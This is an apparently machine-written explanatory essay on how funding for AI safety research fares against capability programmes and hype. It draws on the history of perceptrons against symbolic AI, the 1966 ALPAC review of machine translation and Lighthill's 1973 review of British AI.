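# How funding for AI safety research responds to capability hype and competing programmes

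## What AI safety research competes with for money, computers and people

AI safety research aims to find, understand or prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It includes alignment (getting an AI system to do what its designers intend), interpretability (working out how a trained model arrives at its outputs) and evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Capability research aims to make a technology do more or do it better. Both terms also apply to older technologies. For example, designing a reactor that produces more fuel is capability research, and studying how its cooling could fail is safety research.

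Both kinds of work need money, staff and compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI models. Money can buy staff and compute, but only up to a point. A university group with a large grant still cannot look inside a company's unreleased model, and a well-paid safety team inside that company may have to wait while a training run occupies the processors. Staff are scarce because both kinds of work need much the same skills. An engineer who can keep a large training run going can usually do either, and will get offers from both sides.

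Donors (foundations and wealthy individuals), companies and governments fund AI safety research, and what it competes with depends on who is paying. Inside a company, it competes with training the next model and serving customers. In a government, it competes with capability programmes and everything else in the department's budget. Even a donor with no interest in capability research has to weigh AI safety against other charitable causes, and the groups that the donor supports lose staff to companies. A competing programme is one that draws on the same budget, computers or staff, so that more for one can mean less for the other. Some funders protect the weaker programme with a ring-fenced budget, meaning resources that the people running the competing programme cannot move elsewhere.

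### Where the line blurs

These definitions classify research by its purpose, which is hard to audit. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, published a method for teaching a system goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two short samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The system then practises to score well with the reward model, while people keep supplying new comparisons. The motive was safety, because a hand-written goal tends to leave out things its designers care about, and a capable system may exploit those omissions.

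The same procedure made language models follow instructions, which is what customers pay for. When OpenAI tested its InstructGPT models in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Judged by these raters, a safety technique had done more to improve the answers than a hundredfold increase in size. Training from human feedback soon became ordinary product engineering.

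Counting all such work as safety research makes AI companies appear to spend lavishly on safety, but counting none of it leaves out a method that safety researchers invented for safety reasons. A useful test is whether a company that cared only about sales would pay for the work anyway. If it would, the spending may still reduce harm, but it is poor evidence of how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

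### Level and share

The level of a programme is the absolute amount it gets. Its share is its fraction of the total. The level equals the share multiplied by the total, so the two can move in opposite directions whenever the total changes. Take a laboratory with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (units) | 100 | 400 |
| Safety share | 12% | 6% |
| Safety level (units) | 12 | 24 |
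| Everything else (units) | 88 | 376 |

The laboratory can truthfully announce that it has doubled the compute for safety research, even though it has halved safety's share of the total. Other work used about seven times as much compute as safety work in year 1 and nearly sixteen times as much in year 2. Because total compute grew fourfold, the amount for safety would have fallen only if its share had dropped below 3%.

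Whether the level or the share of resources matters depends on what the safety work has to keep up with. If the task has a fixed size, such as developing one particular test, the level determines how soon it gets done and the share doesn't matter. If each new model brings new behaviour to examine, and larger models bring more of it, safety work can fall behind even when its resources double. Much of the disagreement about whether safety research is doing well comes from people citing different measures from the same table.

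A second source of confusion is that figures may refer to pledges, allocations or spending. A pledge is what a funder announces, an allocation is what it assigns in a budget, and spending is what it pays out or what researchers use. Suppose a government pledges £100 million over five years for a safety institute and allocates £12 million in the first year's budget. Hiring goes slowly, and the institute spends only £7 million that year. All three figures are accurate, but the headlines will report the £100 million. The same applies to compute. A company can promise a fraction of its processors, give a team a quota, and then run fewer of the team's jobs than the quota allows. Comparing one programme's pledges with another's spending makes the first look better resourced than it is.

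### How expectations attract money

Hype here means public expectations about a technology that run ahead of what anyone has shown at the time, whether or not they later prove right. In the late 1950s, for example, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that it took until 1997 for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. The forecast was hype when they made it, even though a machine eventually did what they had predicted. It also helped to bring in military research money. The AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest after expectations were disappointed, came between the forecast and Deep Blue's win.

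*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (Harro van Lente, 2012) describes the sociology of expectations, a small academic field, as the study of how expectations about science and technology arise and circulate informally. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped set out the field's framework. The field's main claim is that a promise both predicts the future and changes what people do now. In van Lente's words, expectations "legitimise, inform and coordinate efforts in research, firms and government".

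Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the mechanism as a cycle. Researchers begin with a vague picture of what a technology could do. Funders and researchers turn this picture into more specific requirements, which define a protected space, meaning a project with a budget in which people can work towards the promise before they have anything to sell. The results feed into the next round of promises. Over several rounds, the gap between promise and technology may close. If it stays open, expectations can collapse suddenly, and they sometimes grow back later in a different form.

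Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that AI researchers in the 1960s promised their military sponsor too much, delivered less, and then promised more in the next proposal because they felt unable to promise less. Garvey also argues that warning funders of a threat works about as well as promising them a benefit, and gives the example of the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who won support for American AI in the early 1980s by warning about a Japanese computing project. This matters for safety research, which mostly has dangers to describe to funders.

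Promises about one technology can also harm its alternatives. According to Pierre-Benoît Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a promiser must be credible, point to an urgent problem and persuade people that one future is better than the alternatives. Molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops therefore presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Joly adds that options without early support stop being viable, because the favoured technology gets cheaper and better as more people use it. His example is farming methods based on ecology, which lost out to modified crops in agricultural research. If he is right, a few years of low funding can do damage that later funding will not undo.

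For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype could harm their research by raising hopes and fears that they could not meet. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds, and some tailored their proposals to whatever the government's strategy favoured that year. The sample is small and limited to one country, and interviews cannot show how much money the exaggeration brought in, but researchers have little reason to invent such an admission.

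Confidence in a technology also depends on how close a person is to it. Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that the people closest to a technology do not always trust it most. His best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the knowledge about accuracy were often less sure of it than the managers and officials who relied on their results. Outsiders committed to a competing technology had the most doubt. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, wanted more spending on bombers and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the curve starts fairly high, dips in the middle and then climbs steeply, which gives the trough its name.

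Funders mostly hear from managers, who sit at the bottom of that trough. The engineers who know the faults rarely present the budget, and managers can easily dismiss the loudest sceptics because those sceptics often have a rival programme to sell. Safety researchers are at a disadvantage because they may know the faults first-hand and still sound like competitors to a funder.

The pattern is only a tendency. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's discussion of the missile case, objects that the graph puts both closeness to the work and political allegiance on one axis. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, raises a more serious difficulty. She found that it was hard to tell the producers of knowledge from its users, and that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their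 own models. People who build a system can be too fond of it, so an engineer's confidence is no more proof of safety than a manager's.

### Four hypotheses

Past competition between safety and capability programmes provides evidence for testing four ideas about how excitement about AI affects safety research. More than one idea can be true in the same case. In the hypothetical laboratory above, for example, safety research received more resources than the year before but a smaller share of the total.

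The most familiar idea is that excitement about capabilities crowds out safety work. Crowding out happens when one programme's growth causes another's resources to fall, and that cause is hard to show. A safety budget that shrinks while a capability budget grows suggests crowding out, but the safety project may have finished or failed. Records of a transfer between budget lines, a memo reassigning engineers, or a processor queue in which safety jobs keep losing their place are better evidence. A comparison between two safety programmes under one funder is better still, if the ring-fenced programme held steady and the unprotected one shrank. If only safety's share of resources fell, there must also be some reason to think safety would have received more had the capability programme stayed small.

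Excitement might instead raise safety funding along with everything else. Joly suggests that broader claims for a technology provoke stronger counter-narratives, and a funder who believes that AI will transform the economy has reason to believe that it could do great harm. If so, safety funding should rise soon after excitement does, the money should be new to the field, and funders should cite capability advances as their reason. Safety funding should also fall when excitement turns to disappointment, even where the safety work itself was going well, which is a harder test. Joly describes something similar in medicine, where the failure of gene therapy led critics and public authorities to reappraise the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

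Relabelling means describing the same work under a new name because the new name attracts money. It makes a field appear to grow when only the labels have changed. Joly says that "biotechnology" in the 1970s, "nanotechnology" in the late 1990s and "synthetic biology" in the 2000s all served as buzzwords to attract resources. Borup and Konrad likewise describe nanotechnology as an umbrella term over existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and report that some scientists found the label limiting as well as useful. In business, HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019) cites a finding that four in ten European start-ups labelled as AI used no AI based on analysing large amounts of data. It is evidence of relabelling if the same people ask the same questions with the same equipment before and after the name change, while new staff and new experiments are evidence against it. A capability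 team can call its work safety to win a grant, just as a safety team can call its work reliability to survive a product review.

The remaining idea is that safety money arrives late, after an accident or a scare. Testing it requires three dates: when experts first gave a specific warning, when the accident happened, and when spending rose. Years of warnings with a flat budget, followed by a jump soon after the accident, would support the idea. Growth before the accident would count against it. The third date has to come from actual spending, not pledges, because a frightened government can announce money sooner than it can spend it. A lag of a year or so proves little, since budgets take that long anyway. Borup and Konrad observed in 2004 that risks had played a minor part in expectations about nanotechnology and were only then becoming more important. This fits the idea, but it is evidence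 about attention to risks, not funding.

All of these tests work best with documents written at the time. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, warn that people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. A programme manager's memoir is therefore weak evidence of what anyone hoped or feared when the budget was approved.

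## Neural networks against symbolic AI, 1958 to 1988

In the 1950s, researchers who wanted to build intelligent machines disagreed about whether to start from the brain or from reasoning. Those who started from the brain built neural networks, which consist of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Instead of writing rules, a trainer shows the network examples, and a procedure adjusts the weights after each mistake. In symbolic AI, the approach that started from reasoning, a programmer writes explicit rules for manipulating symbols, which stand for things such as chess pieces or logical statements, and the computer searches for a sequence of steps that solves the problem. For example, a network might learn to recognise the letter A from several hundred handwritten samples, whereas a symbolic program would need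 someone to describe an A as two sloping lines that meet at the top, with a bar between them.

Neither approach was safety research, but their rivalry is relevant here because they competed for the same few military funders, and neural network research nearly disappeared before it later proved right. Most of the evidence about the money comes from Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He interviewed many of the researchers and two of the Navy's programme officers, but some twenty years after the events, so their figures are rough.

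### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the best-known early network, the perceptron. His Mark 1 machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. The wiring from the sensors to the association units was fixed and mostly random. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change, so engineers now call it a single-layer network. A motor turned a dial to set the weight of each of these connections.

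A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results, and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. After each example, the trainer applies a rule:

new weight = old weight + η × (t − o) × v

Here v is the incoming signal (1 or 0), o is the unit's output, t is the correct output, and η is a small step size. If the output is correct, the weights don't change. If the unit should have fired but didn't, the weights on the active connections increase, and if it fired when it shouldn't have, they decrease. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights can do the task, which is not true of every task, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

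In July 1958, before the Mark 1 existed, Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded science for the US Navy, presented the project to the press in Washington. They simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer, and it correctly classified a square as being on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

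The demonstration had shown far less than that. A perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it could not have told triangles from squares if both shapes had appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and in 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems. He blamed the press for the excitement, but Marshall Yovits, who ran the funding at ONR, told Olazaran that the Navy and the laboratory had welcomed it. Yovits said that a government agency needs publicity to keep its public support.

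Symbolic AI was hyped too. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation, as *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM recounts. Exaggeration alone therefore cannot explain why funders gave up on neural networks and kept paying for symbolic AI.

### What a single layer cannot compute

The standard example is a unit with two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each either 0 or 1. It fires when w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ is at least the threshold θ. To make it fire only when both inputs are on, set both weights to 1 and the threshold to 1.5. "Exclusive or", usually written XOR, means firing when exactly one input is on. That requires four things at once:

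- Both inputs off, so stay silent: 0 < θ
- Only the first on, so fire: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only the second on, so fire: w₂ ≥ θ
- Both on, so stay silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot succeed.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

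| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A person chose these weights, and the difficulty was getting a network to learn them. The trainer knows what the output unit should have done but not the hidden unit, so Rosenblatt's rule has no target for the hidden unit. Specialists knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins explained in a review that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train them.

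Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a thorough study of these limits in the early 1960s and published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They were motivated partly by concern over research funding. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers had been trying to get funds for bigger machines when the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere".

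Minsky and Papert's main theorems concern perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only a small part of the image. One theorem is about parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd or even, which is XOR extended to many inputs. They proved that at least one association unit would have to receive input from every point, so a perceptron cannot compute parity by combining only local evidence. Another theorem is about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. To determine this on a 100 by 100 grid, some units would need input from many hundreds of points.

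A perceptron whose units each see only a small circle cannot always tell whether a figure is connected. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no unit sees both. A certain change at the left end joins the pieces, so it must push the perceptron's total over the threshold. The same is true of a certain change at the right end. Making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces, but the total rises by both amounts, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

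An ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at them too, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it would have been less reassuring to a funder who wanted a useful machine.

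Minsky and Papert proved nothing about training networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Block complained that they had treated something Rosenblatt's group considered a temporary step as if it were the finished structure.

### The Navy's money and ARPA's

Symbolic AI had a much richer funder, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA was set up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and in the early 1960s it began building up a few centres for AI. Olazaran cites an estimate that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Most of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford, according to Communications of the ACM, and ARPA awarded it without formal competition or any commitment to specific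 results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT. He funded MIT generously and later returned there to run the ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's group.

Marvin Denicoff worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s and sometimes funded projects jointly with ARPA. He told Olazaran that ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale because he was doing traditional science and did not promise a large practical pay-off.

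Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered him as better funded. He said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until a few years before. O'Brien may have been counting several agencies, or Rosenblatt's other projects, which included experiments on memory in rats. Without the accounts, nobody can determine Rosenblatt's exact grant income. But both Navy officers agreed that he never got the money for the large machine he wanted.

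ARPA's funding also gave its centres computers, which few other groups could afford. At Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in California, a group building neural networks did not get a digital computer until June 1964, four years into its main contract. Until then, its engineers had to build a circuit to test an idea that a better-equipped group could have simulated.

### Three groups change course

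Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University used its own learning rule, which adjusted weights in proportion to the error. The rule worked for networks with one adjustable layer. With two, Widrow recalled, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 the same rule was working very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories later used such methods in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines. Widrow moved to these kinds of applications because they were succeeding. He also changed the full name of his basic device, the adaline, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element", because neurons had gone out of fashion.

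The SRI group, led by Charles Rosen, started after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959 looking for engineers who could build better weights. It won a small ONR grant and, in 1960, a much bigger contract from the US Army. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test, the researchers trained it on 75 map symbols. After 75 rounds it still got about five of them wrong, and the test ended when the slide projector broke.

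By 1966 the Army money was running out and the group had decided to change direction. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. It also proposed building a mobile robot that would plan its own movements. Rosen told Olazaran that it took eighteen months to two years to sell the robot to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. SRI then became a leading centre of symbolic AI, with many of the same engineers.

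Rosenblatt continued his research, working on a machine that was supposed to see, hear and speak. It was called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. ONR kept supporting some of his smaller projects. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

### Why the networks lost

In the familiar account, Minsky and Papert's 1969 critique triggered the first AI winter and reduced funding for neural networks. *The Perceptron*, an article in the Indian university magazine IISc Connect, gives this version. Minsky encouraged it in 1981, when he told a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert (1988) was more wary, and described the standard history as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale, in which he had been given a part.

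The dates count against the claim that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Widrow and the SRI group had left the field about three years before the book appeared. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" 1969. Even Minsky, talking to Olazaran years after the 1981 interview, said that the perceptron project was already "really dead" when SRI changed course. The evidence also counts against the idea that the book brought on a general AI winter, because AI as a whole was growing while neural networks were short of funding. *Communications of the ACM* reports that membership of the ACM's AI group roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, and then almost tripled by mid-1978.

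A better version of this explanation blames Minsky's criticism rather than the book. Minsky published his main objections in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, and advised the SRI group as a consultant. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s, so the timing fits. But Widrow, Rosen and Nils Nilsson, another leading member of the SRI group, all said they had found out for themselves, without needing Minsky's criticism, that they could not train a second layer.

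O'Brien blamed politics for Rosenblatt's troubles in his last years. American science funding had grown more slowly since about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required military research to have a direct military use. The amendment may well have deprived Rosenblatt of grants at the end of his life, but it came too late to explain what happened in 1966.

Olazaran argues that theorems about single-layer perceptrons became a verdict on neural networks in general because symbolic researchers controlled the resources and the institutions. They had ARPA's money, the computers and the laboratories that trained the next generation. They also decided what counted as AI. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the field's main early anthology, left out neural networks because its editors considered progress there "barely discernible". When *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, hardly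 anyone was in a position to reply. Widrow was busy with antennas, SRI was working on ARPA's robot, and Rosenblatt was short of money.

Olazaran's account fits the dates and, unlike the others, explains how a guess about multilayer networks came to be treated as a result. Its weakness is the principle that technical superiority is the outcome of a scientific controversy and so can never be its cause. This rules out "the machines did not work well enough" as an explanation, even though the people who built them kept offering it. His evidence supports the narrower claim that control of resources helped to make the verdict broad and lasting. That control does not explain why the machines had stalled by 1965.

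Yovits mostly blamed hardware. He said Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period", before anyone could put large numbers of components on a chip, and that a bigger machine would have been pointless even with the money. Rosenblatt himself had called motor-driven weights an intolerable solution for very large systems. Expensive hardware surely held the field back into the 1970s, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because faster machines would not have solved the problem of how to train a hidden unit. Useful networks did not have to be enormous either. NETtalk, which impressed audiences in the late 1980s by learning to pronounce English text, had fewer than 20,000 weights, about three times as many as Minos. Access to computers also depended partly on funding, since ARPA's centres had them and most network groups did not.

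Most plausibly, network research stalled around 1965 for technical reasons, when a better-funded alternative was available, and *Perceptrons* (1969) then let people treat the stall as permanent. There is little sign that symbolic AI directly took funding from network research. ONR and ARPA had separate budgets, and nobody has produced a record of money moving from perceptrons to symbolic AI. Competition for staff and computers is easier to see, above all at SRI, where a whole group of engineers moved from neural networks to symbolic AI.

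### The revival

Some researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, especially in Europe and Japan. Many of them treated the work as neuroscience or psychology, far from the main centres of AI. In the United States, a solution to the training problem may have gone unused for years. Paul Werbos told Olazaran that in 1972, as a doctoral student at Harvard, he wrote a 20-page paper on how to train a multilayer perceptron, but was told that this was not enough for a PhD. He then applied the technique to political forecasting and finished his thesis in 1974.

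In about 1981 Werbos asked Charles Smith, then at MIT, to support a project applying the technique to neural networks. By his account, Smith turned him down and then moved to a Californian foundation, where he helped fund the group that made the idea famous. David Rumelhart, a leader of that group, firmly denied having heard of Werbos at the time. The story of the refusals rests on Werbos's memory, but the record includes his thesis and a 1981 conference paper that pointed towards using the technique in neural networks.

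The technique is back-propagation. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it for neural networks in 1986, and David Parker and Yann le Cun had independently developed similar methods at about the same time. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output that a computer can calculate. The program measures the error at the output and passes it backwards through the connections. A hidden unit with output o gets the following error signal:

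hidden error = o × (1 − o) × sum of (connection weight × error signal of the unit it feeds)

This gives the hidden unit what it lacked in the 1960s, which was an error to learn from.

Two researchers at MIT estimated that the field grew from about 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. At a conference in Utah in 1986, a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him. About 160 people attended that conference, and 1,500 attended one in San Diego the following year.

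DARPA, which was then spending heavily on symbolic AI, commissioned a study of neural networks in October 1987 and made Widrow its director. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year. Its deputy director of research called the programme a gamble, because theory did not yet support the belief that large networks would do well on large problems. That belief proved right, and today's leading AI models are neural networks trained by back-propagation.

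If Werbos's dates are right, a workable training method took about fourteen years to be generally adopted. Slow computers would have limited its use during that time, so the lack of support delayed progress by less than fourteen years. Neural network research survived where it did not depend on ARPA's approval, including in European laboratories, a private foundation and telephone engineering, so Joly's warning that neglected options stop being viable was too pessimistic in this case.

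The revival of neural networks does not show that funders should keep every struggling approach alive, because people remember the approach that came back and nobody keeps a list of the ones that deserved to be abandoned. Denicoff had lost count of the researchers who told him they needed just one more year or one more million dollars. A programme officer who looked at Minos's results in 1966 had decent reasons to stop funding similar machines. Funders had much less excuse for neglecting the question that Minsky and Papert had left open in 1969, since studying it did not require a large machine. Werbos was still asking for the chance to work on it in 1981.

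## Machine translation and British AI after critical reviews, 1966 to 1976

Neural network research lost its funding gradually, as one group after another ran out of money or ideas. Between 1966 and 1976, governments made more deliberate cuts to three other areas of AI. American agencies cut funding for machine translation after a committee compared it with human translators. Britain's main funder of university science lost confidence in AI after a mathematician reviewed the field. ARPA, which paid for most American AI, moved money from open-ended research to projects with a military use.

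Commentators later called such periods AI winters, but the cuts had different causes. Some came from disappointment with results, and others from new rules about what a funder could pay for. A research group can respond to disappointment by producing better results, but this does not help if the rules exclude its work.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences about subjects such as crude oil and dynamite. The goal was to turn Russian scientific papers into English "indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist", according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). Over about ten years, three government agencies put $19.8 million into the research. The Department of Defense provided $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation (NSF) $6.6 million and the Central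 Intelligence Agency $1.3 million.

The same agencies asked for the review through the director of the NSF, who approached the National Academy of Sciences in October 1963. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members worked at Harvard, which had received $1.3 million of the money, so it was not a panel of hostile outsiders. The committee decided that the agencies could justify such research either as good science relevant to their missions or as a way to get cheaper or better translations soon. Most of the support had been for the second, practical purpose, so the committee compared the machines with human translators.

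The Air Force had been running a machine translation service since February 1964, with people correcting the computer's output. Its main rival was the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that paid specialists to translate at home. ALPAC collected these figures:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with human correction | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days on average |
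| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | No figure |
| Air Force contract translators | $33 (Russian words) | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| JPRS | $16 (English words) | 50 pages in 15 days |

The cost figure for machine translation left out overheads and equipment, whereas the JPRS price included overheads. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, which narrows the gap somewhat, but machine translation was still more expensive.

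Reader tests also favoured human translation. In physics, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human correction reduced those gaps to 11% and 13%. In earth sciences, correction reduced the comprehension gap only from 25% to 23%. Seven science editors ranked ten translations and preferred those from JPRS overall, but with only five documents from each service, the committee's own statistical test could not rule out chance.

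The committee also found little need for the machines. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The federal government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine that cost nothing to run could not have saved more than that. Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, agreed that the machines served no useful purpose without human correction. He still expected fully automatic translation to work one day, but thought it would require basic knowledge that nobody yet had.

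ALPAC recommended that the government fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. It also recommended modest work on making human translation faster and cheaper. Other members of the Academy feared that agencies would read the criticism and cancel the linguistics too, so Pierce added an estimate of what linguistics needed. He proposed four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $3 million in total. This was more than the agencies had been spending on machine translation and related work, which averaged about $2 million a year.

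The fear was reasonable. Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded work on language processing at the time was aimed at full machine translation, so linguistic research had little independent support. Safety research can be in the same position if funders pay for it as part of a capability programme. When the product disappoints, they may stop funding the whole programme, including work that was going well.

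Many translation projects ended after 1966. Pangeanic, a translation company, nevertheless argues that people exaggerate the ALPAC report's effect, because some American projects continued, notably at Wayne State University. The committee reinforced doubts that funders already had. Its spending figures show that Air Force support fell by more than half between 1959 and 1962, and dropped again from $2.0 million in 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965, before the report came out. The figures end in 1965, so they cannot show how deep the later cuts were.

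Some of the work survived elsewhere and in less ambitious forms. A version of the Georgetown system was running at a European atomic research centre in Ispra, Italy. The West German military's translation agency used a computer to print a glossary of the technical terms in each document for its human translators. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. ALPAC thought such aids were more promising than automatic translation.

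### Lighthill's verdict on British AI

Britain's best-known AI centre was at the University of Edinburgh. Donald Michie became director of the university's Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965, and the university says a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception followed in October 1966. Expectations were still high in 1972, when some scientists predicted an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

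The group applied to the Science Research Council, which funded British university science. The group wanted a DEC-10, an expensive American computer that most American AI researchers used. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on the flow of air and water. Flowers wanted an outsider's view, and Lighthill had no background in AI. According to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), Lighthill spent 39 days on his report and charged £491.40.

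The council published his survey in 1973 with replies by four researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill ran no tests and collected no costs of the kind that ALPAC had used. He read the literature and drew on the views of about fifty people. He then divided AI into three categories:

| Category | Kind of work | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
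| A: advanced automation | Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out chemical structures | Some respectable results, but far fewer than expected |
| B: building robots | General programs and robots that imitate human abilities, as a bridge between A and C | Failing, both in its results and as a bridge |
| C: computer studies of the central nervous system | Computer models that test theories of the brain and mind | Some respectable results, mostly useful to psychology |

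Lighthill compared work in category A with ordinary engineering, which set a high standard. A British company had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. By contrast, he thought large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he cited ALPAC's findings on translation.

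Lighthill's main technical explanation for AI's disappointing results was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* choices at each of *r* steps, it faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences. With ten choices at each step, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a trillion, so a computer a million times faster would let the program search only six steps further. Programs could avoid most of this search by using rules of thumb, but people had to supply the rules, and rules for one subject rarely worked in another. Lighthill saw the same limit in chess programs, which played at the level of an English county club player and relied on human knowledge to judge positions.

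Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British projects. But he predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, while A and C would merge into neighbouring subjects such as engineering and psychology.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that category B should stand for basic research. Its purpose was to find general principles of intelligent behaviour, and the other two categories depended on its ideas and programming languages. He considered robots useful because they exposed problems, such as the messiness of real images, that researchers overlooked when they prepared data by hand. But he conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, and proposed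 sending young researchers to America and buying a suitable computer.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He argued that several ideas Sutherland credited to AI had come from elsewhere, including machine translation. He also thought it would be disastrous either to cut AI as a bad thing or to give it special access to money as a good thing, because the label covered too many different activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, defended AI as a way of making theories of the mind precise enough to test.

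Michie complained that category B really meant any experimental programming without an obvious use in A or C. Computer chess went into B, for example, while a robot that packed parcels went into A. His objection is strong because a category defined by its lack of applications is bound to look short of them. Edinburgh's researchers had in fact helped launch a company to sell software from their work, according to a historian Agar cites. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field, with two areas joined by a bridge, in an earlier report to the council. He concludes that Lighthill must have borrowed it, directly or indirectly.

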